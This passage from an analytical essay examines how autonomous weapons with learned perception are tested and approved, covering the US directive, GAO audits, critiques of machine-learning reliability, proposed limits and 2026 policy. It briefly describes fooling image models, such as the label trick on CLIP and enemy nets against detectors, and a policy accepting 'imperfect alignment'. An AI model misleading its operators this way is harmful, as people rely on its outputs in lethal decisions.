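Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewers must verify that the tests assessed its performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Because the tests will miss some things, the reviewers must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found later, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the input data and the way units use the weapon.

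A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Moving the launcher drone from farmland to a city would presumably require a new review. Nets over the launch tubes might also require one if the original case assumed bare launchers, but the review could start only after someone noticed the nets and reported them. Smaller software changes don't need senior approval, though testers still have to check that the changes haven't weakened critical safety features.

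The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so even an urgent weapon formally has to go through realistic trials. But a waiver removes the reviews in which officials would have checked that the trials took place.

Outsiders can hardly judge how well any of this works. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress gets more information. The department must report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must notify it of waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

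The directive also does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically, either as a maximum error rate or as a minimum number of trials. It leaves the research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Some flexibility makes sense because the directive ties the standard of testing to the consequences of a mistake, and an error by a gun that fires at missiles over open sea usually matters less than an error by a drone over a town. But without a threshold, two reviewers could both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions from the same results. Any threshold would also be subject to statistical limits on what a finite number of tests can prove.

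### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It says the new text should respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, but does not specify which parts of the directive should change.

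The deadline was 3 September 2026. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have issued one without publishing it. The law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about changes within 30 days, but the Congressional Research Service mentions no duty to tell the public. The 2023 version seems to be the latest public text, so it is not known whether the testing requirements have changed.

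The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Two White House officials will review the methods before any publication. The memorandum also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. With common methods, officials could compare results from different programmes. A shared range could let smaller programmes test against a practised team playing the enemy, which they could not afford to assemble themselves.

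The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the conditions a system was intended for. An approval for stated conditions rests on reliability. If the revised directive requires robustness in this wider sense, testers will need evidence about conditions that nobody has listed, and supporters of testing do not usually claim to supply that.

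### From policy to test plan

The directive states what the evidence must support but leaves most of the method to others. A National Academies committee supplied some of that method in its 2023 study of Air Force testing. It recommended that the Air Force name a senior officer or civilian executive to lead AI testing, because responsibility was scattered, and invest in red teams able to attack learned models. It also wanted testing to continue throughout development and after fielding. A conventional missile changes little between its last test and its first use, but engineers may retrain a detector every few weeks, and each retraining can break something that worked before.

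Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose organizing the work around the claims and evidence of an assurance case, which a programme would keep updating over the system's whole life. They intend the process to work for every route by which the Pentagon buys equipment, including the fast ones. For the launcher detector, part of the case file might look like this:

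| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It finds at least three in four launchers over open farmland in daylight | Results on the independent test images and in flights against a hiding crew | Snow, a new camera, nets over the tubes |
| Operators notice when it stops working | A field trial in which testers secretly degraded the video | New crews, a redesigned screen |
| The drone runs the software that the testers examined | A matching digital fingerprint of the files | Any update |

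The third column helps testers decide which tests to repeat after a change. If engineers change only the screen, testers can repeat the trial with operators and keep the results on images. If engineers change the camera, testers also need new images. Without such a file, testers must either repeat every test after each change or guess which results still count. The file can't list changes that nobody has imagined, though, so somebody still has to watch for conditions that don't appear in it.

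Britain's rules apply more widely than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon, so it would apply to an unarmed drone's detector that the American directive leaves out. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for applying the policy, and in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) those officers describe progress since 2024. The American directive is more specific about weapons, particularly about when a changed weapon must go back to senior officials.

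### What the auditors found

Three GAO audits for Congress give the best public view of how closely American practice matches these policies. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. They also use digital twins, which are computer models of a particular product that engineers update with data from the real one. The Pentagon's policies for software and for urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding, largely lacked them, and those two routes account for most weapons spending.

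This gap matters more for learned systems than for tanks. Suppose the enemy puts nets over its launchers, engineers retrain the detector in three days, and a full field trial takes three weeks. During the trial, the commander must choose between an old version that no longer works well and a new one that nobody has fully tested. Frequent small tests with simulated nets would shorten the wait, provided those nets resemble the real ones.

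GAO made 13 recommendations. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, that the Navy require formal agreements for getting feedback from users. All 13 remained open in March 2026, and some of the promised revisions are not due until 2027 or January 2028. The comparison with companies is limited because they rarely face an opponent who studies a product in order to defeat it. Adopting their methods would make tests faster and more frequent, but would not necessarily make the enemy in those tests more realistic.

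The second audit concerns the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which has overseen operational testing for more than four decades. The directive relies heavily on this office to oversee the standards for realistic trials, approve test plans for the largest programmes and others under its oversight, and judge whether the tests took enemy action into account. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its workforce and drop any functions that were redundant or the law did not require. Its authorized civilian positions fell by about half.

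In June 2026 GAO reported that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. If the list stayed the same length, the number of programmes per civilian position, including administrative positions, rose from about two to almost four. The remaining officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They saw a growing risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

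Some of these officers worried that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported the concern but did not find that any service had done so. The directive's testing rules for autonomous weapons apply whichever route a programme takes, but people still need to check the programmes on each route.

### Ten AI projects

The third audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), covered "responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI trustworthy. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, so some resemble the systems discussed here more than others. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

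Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. Every perception system carries some risk in war, so a team that has found none has probably not looked hard enough yet, though an early-stage project may have a good excuse. Seven respondents expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after fielding, and three did not know whether anyone would. That uncertainty is more troubling for the case for thorough testing than the answers about risk, because an approval for stated conditions depends on somebody noticing when the conditions change.

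Four respondents also said that their project's requirements did not match the department's six principles for responsible AI, one of which encourages monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles.

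Ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO cautioned against generalizing from them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey shows that there was uncertainty about monitoring in some projects, but not how common it was. The answers are also more than a year old.

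Oliverio reports that the division that supports responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan. A council meant to settle common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both.

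### If the rules are not followed

Critics who focus on these audits say that the rules look sound but the Pentagon does not carry them out. Supporters of testing mostly accept the evidence, but conclude that the Pentagon should improve its testing and hire more testers to fill the shortage. They can add that the written rules helped to expose the problem by giving auditors a standard to measure the Pentagon against.

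This reply is fair on the available evidence. The audits found fewer overseers, outdated policies and gaps in planning, but they do not show that the Pentagon has fielded an autonomous weapon after inadequate tests. Because the reviews are secret, the public could not easily find out if it had.

Supporters defend approval on the condition that testing is thorough. Their reply therefore implies, though they seldom say so, that a force with half as many testers should approve fewer weapons, or approve them for narrower conditions. The Pentagon is instead trying to field more AI faster, under a strategy it adopted in January 2026. The shortage of testers is also partly deliberate, since the department's own leadership ordered the cuts. If political leaders regularly treat testing as the easiest thing to give up, a policy that is safe only with thorough testing may not be safe in practice, however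 well written it is.

### If following the rules is not enough

Other critics argue that the rules would fall short even with unlimited staff, because testers can include only the countermeasures they think of. To apply the directive's phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures", someone must judge before the war what an enemy could realistically do. In early 1973 an Israeli test of tanks against Saggers would probably have used a handful of missiles, because the army expected to face them in small numbers. Such a test would have missed the danger even if it had been honest, independent and repeated every month.

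Supporters answer that the approval never covered such a case. A weapon approved against scattered missile teams is not approved against massed ones, so when the enemy changes its methods, the force should stop, retest and approve again. They also point to safeguards in the directive that work even against problems nobody predicted. Limits on time and area reduce the harm from errors, whatever their cause, as in the fuel tanker example. Monitoring and rapid reprogramming are meant to deal with the surprises that still occur.

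Some of these safeguards are more dependable than others. Engineers can enforce limits on where and when a weapon operates without trusting the learned model, because the weapon can check its position and the time with simple instruments, at least while the enemy isn't interfering with navigation. A limit such as "only against bare launchers" is much harder to enforce, because the weapon must use machine perception, whose reliability is in doubt, to tell whether a launcher is bare. Reprogramming requires examples of the new threat, which a force often gets by suffering its first losses, so it would help more later in a war than at the start.

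Supporters also argue that rival approaches depend on testing. A state that limits its weapons to certain targets needs tests to check whether the weapons attack only those targets, and a force that fields early and updates every week needs them to know whether each version is better than the last. Even in war, detectors are often used on known equipment in ordinary weather, where a test can reveal a poor system before anyone relies on it.

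This argument supports testing more strongly than it supports relying on approval. Knowing that a detector finds 80% of launchers over farmland helps a commander only if someone can tell, in time to act, when the farmland or launchers differ from those in the test. Under the directive, a monitoring regime is supposed to detect such changes, but three of the ten respondents in GAO's survey could not say whether their system would be continuously monitored.

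## The case that training cannot cover war

Some critics of autonomous weapons doubt that monitoring can reliably catch harmful changes in time, and they do not think that more testers would fix this. Their case for restricting learned systems has five steps:

1. The images and signals that a system may receive in battle have no fixed limit.
2. Its training data are a finite sample, and all of them come from the past.
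3. The enemy chooses some of what the system receives, and hides the data its developers most need.
4. Good test results therefore do not justify trusting the system in new conditions.
5. States must therefore limit the tasks they give it.

Many people who defend parts of this argument do not go on to call for legal limits. Computer scientists have supplied most of the reasons for distrusting test results, but several of them ask instead for better-trained operators or harder tests. The ICRC does want legal limits. The case for such limits depends on a judgement about the burden of proof as well as on facts about machine learning. An official who thinks a force may use a weapon until somebody shows it to be dangerous can agree that test results are weak evidence and still field the weapon.

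### What a model learns from examples

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, illustrate the problem for a military audience with a curve-fitting example. A model has to learn the relationship y = x² from 11 slightly inaccurate measurements. The fitted curve follows the true one where the measurements lie close together but drifts away from it across a gap, where a more flexible model, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly. The model still gives an answer for every point in the gap, without any indication that the answer is a guess.

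A smaller example shows why the data alone cannot prevent this. Suppose a model has seen the exact points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The curve y = x² passes through all of them, but so does y = x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the added term is zero at each point. At x = 3 the added term equals 6c, so the prediction is 9 if c is 0, 15 if c is 1, and 3 if c is −1. To choose between these curves, an engineer has to add an assumption, such as a preference for simple curves. Computer scientists call this inductive bias.

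A test score applies to future inputs only if they resemble the test examples. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that ranks a site as a likely target because the site resembles hostile ones from earlier conflicts. After the developers collected their data, however, a civilian supply operation began to produce the same pattern. The system identifies the pattern correctly, but the pattern no longer indicates an enemy, and only someone who knows about the change would notice the problem.

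Stadelmann and colleagues want operators to understand how these models fail, to train alongside them in realistic exercises, and to keep making real decisions. They stop short of asking states to ban particular tasks.

### Failures that testers cannot list

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that a system will perform as it did in tests only if the data it collects in the field are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to those its developers used. Dust, damage and enemy action make this unlikely. A commander can therefore know that failures will happen without knowing what they will be.

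Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts failures found in testing with failures that first appear in combat. If testers find that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor makes an error that never appeared in testing, such as mistaking a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

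UNIDIR (2021), announcing the study, quoted Holland Michel as calling the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Even a system that is usually right will make errors with repeated use. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right about 95% of image patches and needs up to 30 patches to judge one item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 30 patches is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. But any component, including a rifle, will eventually fail if a force uses it often enough, so inevitability alone is weak support for special limits. The case for them depends on the failures being hard to foresee and on how much harm each one does.

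Driverless cars offer some evidence about foresight, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied crashes in San Francisco. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, divides them into four kinds:

| Kind of crash | Share | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
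| Another vehicle hits the car from behind after it brakes, possibly for an obstacle that is not there | 50% | No |
| The car responds badly to something unexpected that others do | 33% | No |
| The car misses an object | 10% | Yes |
| The car sees correctly but plans badly | 7% | Yes |

In the best-known case, from October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise. The car's software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, yet the car sped up. It braked only once it detected her, and she ended up under the car, where it had no sensors. The car then drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Cummings thinks few human drivers would have started moving again after such a collision.

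These figures show how the cars crashed but not how often, so they cannot show whether people drive more safely than the cars do. They do show that skilled developers with years of road data failed to anticipate the kinds of crash that made up 83% of the total. No enemy was trying to cause those crashes, so weapons developers probably face a harder problem.

Cummings nevertheless rejects a general ban on AI in weapons, partly because the same technology runs household devices and aircraft route planners. She wants physical test ranges and strict certification, because the unexpected failures came to light on real roads. But Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for prohibiting generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) in weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, or confident false outputs.

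Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also cited unreliability as a reason to limit their use. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over its use of Claude, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in a statement that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make the systems more reliable. His judgement was about the models of early 2026 and might not hold for better ones, whereas the five-step argument would apply to any learned model, however advanced.

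### Why endless inputs settle nothing

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) contrasts finite datasets with a real environment's "unbounded set of possibilities". The contrast is correct, but it doesn't show that a learned system will fail. A child who learns to add column by column can add numbers of any length that she has never seen, because every column works the same way. Similarly, a launcher detector could handle countless new images if it has learned something that is true of launchers in all of them.

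A single new input can also defeat a system if what it has learned doesn't apply. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the regularity a model has learned breaks when conditions change. This is more plausible for some regularities than others. If the launcher detector relies on the ploughed field in its training images, it will fail as soon as a launcher parks on a road. The row of tubes is a better guide and may still work in snow or with a new camera, though a net will hide it. The vehicle's length is better still, because the enemy can't make the vehicle much shorter without redesigning the missile. Decoys make the tubes a less reliable guide, because inflatable launchers have them as well as real ones.

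Mathematicians can prove that column addition works for every pair of numbers, but nobody has a comparable proof for a launcher detector. Even for addition, a test score may not show what a model has learned. A network trained on three-digit sums might have learned to carry, or it might have found a shortcut that fails on longer numbers, and testing it on other three-digit sums would not necessarily show which.

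A perception system is likely to perform worse in war than in tests when the enemy can influence what its sensor sees. Kroll and Berzins, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, go further and conclude that real performance is necessarily lower than performance in tests. That conclusion is too strong, because testers can choose harder images than the enemy happens to present. In *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on British defence, Pearson, Jolley and Evans listed operating with little data in new settings and coping with deliberate deception as open research questions. They added that the enemy might use its own AI to run the deception.

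### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, can look like a proof of the missing premise. It concerns inputs outside the training data. If every possible way of labelling those inputs is equally likely, every learning method has the same average error rate on them as guessing.

Suppose a detector has to classify two images it has never seen, each as a launcher or not a launcher. There are four possible sets of true labels. Model A labels both images as launchers, and model B labels only the first as a launcher.

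| True labels | Correct answers, model A | Correct answers, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher, launcher | 2 | 1 |
| Launcher, other | 1 | 2 |
| Other, launcher | 1 | 0 |
| Other, other | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of answers also averages one correct out of two. The training images do not change this, because every labelling of the new images is still possible and counts equally.

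The result depends on that equal weighting, which counts a world where a launcher turns into a fuel tanker after a cloud passes as much as a world where it stays a launcher. Real objects keep their shape, and nearby images usually show similar things, so some methods do much better than others in practice. The theorem doesn't prove that detectors must fail in war, because the same reasoning would prove that they can't find stop signs and that people can't learn from experience.

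The theorem shows that success on unseen inputs requires assumptions that the training data can't supply, just as three points can't determine which of the many curves through them is the right one. In war, an enemy can try to make those assumptions false. The theorem doesn't help us judge how often the enemy will succeed, because an average over all imaginable worlds is little guide to one opponent with a limited supply of nets and paint.

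### Replies to the argument

Supporters of testing can reply that training need not cover the whole of war, because a force can narrow a system's operating envelope until the data cover it well. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects flying towards it over open sea will meet few kinds of target and few things that resemble them. Kroll and Berzins agree that such bounds allow strong safety claims, but warn that the claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true. Setting an envelope also does not give a force control over what happens inside it. The civilian supply site in the example from Stadelmann and colleagues could lie in an approved district, be seen on a clear day and match an approved type of target.

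The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a legal limit on where a weapon may operate and what it may target also restricts it to a narrow set of conditions. They disagree about who should set that limit and whether good test results are enough reason to widen it.

Another reply is that broad pretraining makes models less fragile. Engineers first train a model on a large, varied collection, such as captioned images from the internet, and then adjust it using a smaller military set. A model that has already seen trucks in snow, fog and mud may have learned the shapes and materials that stay the same in all of them. It might then recognize a launcher in snow even if every labelled launcher in the military set stood in a summer field. Engineers would have to measure how much this helps.

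Those who argue that training cannot cover war can answer that the internet contains few images of equipment an enemy keeps hidden, and that a broader model may have learned more things an enemy can exploit. Popular Science describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned images, identified the apple as an iPod. The label worked because CLIP had learned to read to some extent, which a model trained only on images of fruit would not have done. Newer models may well resist this particular label. The experiment shows that broad training can introduce new weaknesses, but not that it does more harm than good.

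People also fail when an enemy surprises them, as Israeli commanders did in 1973 and 2023. Limiting machines saves lives only if whatever replaces them does better, and that might be a tired gunner with a blurred screen or an artillery barrage across the whole field. Stadelmann and colleagues answer that people and models make different kinds of errors. A person can ask why the present case differs from earlier ones. Deployed models generally do not learn from their mistakes until engineers retrain them, so a drone may repeat an error that a crew would make only once.

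Copies of a model can also all fail together. Suppose each of 100 crews has a 2% chance of wrongly attacking a fuel tanker under an unfamiliar kind of net. If they judge independently, about two will attack on average, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. Now suppose 100 drones run the same model and always respond alike, with a 2% chance that they attack. The expected number of wrong attacks is again two, but there is a 2% chance of 100. Real crews are less independent than this because they share training and doctrine, and real drones don't always respond alike because they see their targets from different angles. The risk of shared failure is still a good reason to limit how many drones a force releases at once. The example does not show that people make fewer errors overall, or that a person checking the drones would catch the drones' errors.

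### Which limits would help

The UN and the ICRC renewed their joint call for binding rules in August 2026. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they want to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people.

A weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its operator cannot foresee the outcome of using force. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". Gaps in training are only part of the reason. Even if a drone recognised launchers perfectly, a commander who sent it to search 100 square kilometres for any launcher would not know which one it would strike or when. Better training would not solve that problem, but a smaller search area would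 reduce it.

The word "unpredictable" also needs a threshold. A strict reading would prohibit all learned detectors, because every one makes some errors that nobody can foresee, while a loose reading might allow any weapon with a respectable test score. The phrase "sufficient confidence" in the American directive has much the same problem.

The ban on targeting people has a separate moral basis, which would hold even if recognition were perfect. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The ban also has a practical basis. A person who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a camera may not show the difference.

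For the remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC has proposed limits on use since 2021. They cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and require effective human supervision. Other proposals go further and require a person to approve each strike. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank, puts keeping a human in the loop first among five safeguards it wants Congress to adopt. For an armed launcher drone, the main limits might look like this:

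| Limit | Example | What has to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Missile launchers only | Recognition | The drone mistakes a tanker for a launcher |
| Place | Ten square kilometres without homes | Navigation, and current information about the area | Jamming, or people who have moved in |
| Duration | Twenty minutes | A clock | Civilians arrive within the twenty minutes |
| Human approval | An operator confirms each strike | A radio link, time and independent information | Jamming, haste or automation bias |

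Limits on where and how long a system may search fit the argument best, since neither relies on the model recognizing objects correctly. Suppose civilian trucks enter the search area at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2), which is about 15% for a twenty-minute search and 95% for a six-hour one. The shorter search gives the model far fewer chances to mistake a truck for a launcher, but it will miss a launcher that comes out of hiding after half an hour.

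Limiting a weapon to certain targets depends on the weapon recognising them. Popular Science asked Holland Michel about weapons that would attack only other machines. He replied that if incomplete data about a building led such a weapon to attack people, "you're back to square one". The choice of target still matters, because some targets are harder to confuse with civilian objects. For example, many trucks look like a truck-mounted launcher under a net, but nothing civilian looks much like a missile skimming the sea towards a warship.

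Requiring human approval for every strike changes the weapon most, because the drone is then no longer an autonomous weapon. An operator with recent reports about the area could stop an attack on the civilian supply site, which a time limit or a map boundary could not. Stadelmann and colleagues find that such oversight helps when operators have time and can evaluate the output independently, but that it can become a formality when they are under pressure. Approval also requires a connection to the operator, so it restricts the weapon most when communications are jammed, and jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy.

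### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block a proposal that most support. This happened at the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement to negotiate a binding treaty.

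The states instead gave a group of government experts a mandate to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. The states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

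The dispute in Geneva was mainly about law. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. A government could accept every criticism of machine learning and still agree with Russia, because existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Most participating governments replied that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol.

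Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count. JURIST describes the same 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so fewer may be firmly committed.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and Cummings cites the gaps in its membership as evidence that a ban on AI in weapons would be impractical.

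## The case for fielding early and adapting

The United States, which resisted a binding treaty in Geneva, spent 2026 trying to get AI to its forces faster. Supporters of that policy can agree with critics of machine learning that no collection of examples covers everything that can happen in war, but they see this as a reason to field systems early. If the next enemy will do things that no tester has imagined, more months of testing will reveal little about them, and troops may die in those months for lack of a better tool. On this view, a force should field a reasonably good system, find out where it fails, and correct it faster than the enemy can change.

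Under this approach, the launcher detector would go on drones as soon as it clearly beats a tired analyst watching video, even if nobody has flown it over snow. When it starts missing launchers in the first snow, crews send back the video, engineers retrain the model, and the drones get a new version within days. A force that waits for winter trials avoids some of those misses, but its drones fly all summer without the detector.

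### The American policy of speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this view policy in an AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026. He told the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its users intend. The newest commercial models should reach troops within 30 days of public release, and suppliers' ability to meet that deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying from them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where he wants obstacles removed.

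The 30-day rule applies to frontier models, the large general-purpose systems the department uses for office work, planning and decision support. It sets no deadline for a small detector on a drone. The board's power is broader, and it could presumably waive parts of the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 because the directive is departmental policy rather than law, though Hegseth does not mention it.

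Under the strategy, developers put systems in operators' hands, collect feedback "within days not years", and send out updates. Whether a system keeps its funding will depend largely on how much people use it and how it affects their missions. Neither measure is the same as accuracy. For example, analysts might use a fast target-ranking tool every day without knowing that a tenth of its entries are wrong.

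Three days later Hegseth defended the strategy at SpaceX's rocket factory in Texas. He attacked the traditional path from laboratory to prototype to test for its "hubris" in assuming that anyone can easily predict the future (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). He argued that a department that never accepts failure never learns, so he promised quarterly mock battles in which units would try new methods and study what went wrong. He described the alternative as sending troops to fight with yesterday's tools.

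SpaceX has advantages that an army in battle often lacks. It has lost many uncrewed rockets in tests, but each one sent back measurements until it broke up, and most of the debris fell into the sea. SpaceX also had no enemy adapting to defeat its next design.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June extended the emphasis on speed to the intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The White House tells agencies to make the best commercial models available "without delay", and gives them 120 days to speed up buying procedures and start exchanges for sharing data and models. Such exchanges would help a force adapt, because one agency's images of a new launcher could reach another agency's engineers. The memorandum does not repeat the 30-day deadline.

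In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission includes a duty to "operationalize adaptation". The Pentagon wants the command to begin work by 1 October 2027, but needs Congress to authorize it.

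### Finkel on recovering from surprise

Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel who had commanded a tank brigade, made a more careful case for adaptation fifteen years earlier in *On Flexibility* (2011). He thinks armies depend too heavily on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield, which generally does not work, and should instead prepare to recover quickly from weapons and methods they did not expect. To do this, they need doctrine that does not depend entirely on one way of fighting, a varied set of weapons that are easy to modify, commanders who may act on their own judgement, and a way to spread lessons between units.

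Finkel grades recovery on a scale, which Marcus (2014), in *On Flexibility*, a review of the book, sets out. The most successful forces overcome the surprise and answer it with a counter-move of their own. Others neutralize the damage or merely reduce it, and a force that cannot even reduce it has failed. Finkel applies the scale to seven cases:

| Force | Surprise | Did it recover? |
|---|---|---|
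| German army, Second World War | The Soviet T-34 tank | Yes |
| German air defence, Second World War | British chaff | Yes |
| Israeli army, 1973 | Massed anti-tank weapons | Yes |
| Israeli air force, 1973 | Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles | Yes |
| British army, Second World War | German armour | Too slowly |
| French army, 1940 | The German armoured offensive | No |
| Soviet army, Afghanistan | Guerrilla warfare | No |

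Of these cases, the German recovery from chaff is the closest to a failure of machine perception. The Germans first fitted fighters with upward-firing guns to attack the bombers from below (Asher, 2015, in *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*), rather than trying to clear the false echoes from their radar screens. Later they built a receiver that homed in on the radio transmitters of the leading British aircraft, which let ground stations track the whole stream of bombers. Similarly, a force whose launcher detector fails against nets might do better to listen for the launcher's radio than to keep retraining the detector on images.

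Finkel studied only seven cases, and he knew how each one ended before he judged how flexible the force had been. France fell in six weeks, so its army may have lacked time as much as flexibility, while the Channel protected Britain as its army learned. Germany recovered from both of its surprises but still lost the war. Asher, a retired Israeli intelligence officer, accepts the value of flexibility but argues that it should not replace the effort to know the enemy, because knowing an enemy's intentions makes surprise less likely.

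### Israel's recovery in 1973

By the third day of the 1973 war, the Israeli army had lost 40% of its tanks, according to the Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire*. Tank units then changed how they dealt with the Sagger anti-tank missiles that had surprised them. A Sagger takes about 25 seconds to reach its maximum range of three kilometres, and the soldier who fires it must steer it all the way. A tank crew that saw the launch could move, or shoot at the soldier to spoil his aim, and commanders added artillery and infantry to keep the missile teams under fire. These changes required no new equipment. According to Marcus, Finkel gives much of the credit to the army's informal habits, which let officers on the spot change tactics fairly quickly.

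The air force took longer to adapt. Its pilots reduced the heat their aircraft gave off and, after the first losses, adopted a new method of attack. Asher writes that the air force, working with Israeli industry, cracked the SA-6's electronic guidance by the end of the war. That last step most resembles retraining a detector, because engineers had to obtain and analyse examples of an unfamiliar signal. The work took much of the war, which lasted less than three weeks.

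Israel also had to survive until these changes took effect. It called up more than 300,000 reservists within 72 hours, and recovery teams went out at night to drag damaged tanks back for repair. The United States sent almost a hundred aircraft and large amounts of ammunition. By mid-October, Israeli forces were attacking on both fronts.

The CIA (1975) concluded that enemy tanks had hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed. Israel lost more than 800 tanks, so Sagger missiles and all other weapons together probably account for about 200. The CIA's figure covers both fronts and the whole war, so the missiles may have done a larger share of the damage in Sinai in the first days. Even so, better tactics against them can explain only part of the Israeli recovery. The American historian Williamson Murray credits the Israelis with "significant combat adaptations in a short period", and the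 CIA also praised small units for recovering quickly. But without reserves, repair crews and a rich ally, a force that adapted just as fast might have lost before its new tactics spread.

### How Ukraine retrains its models

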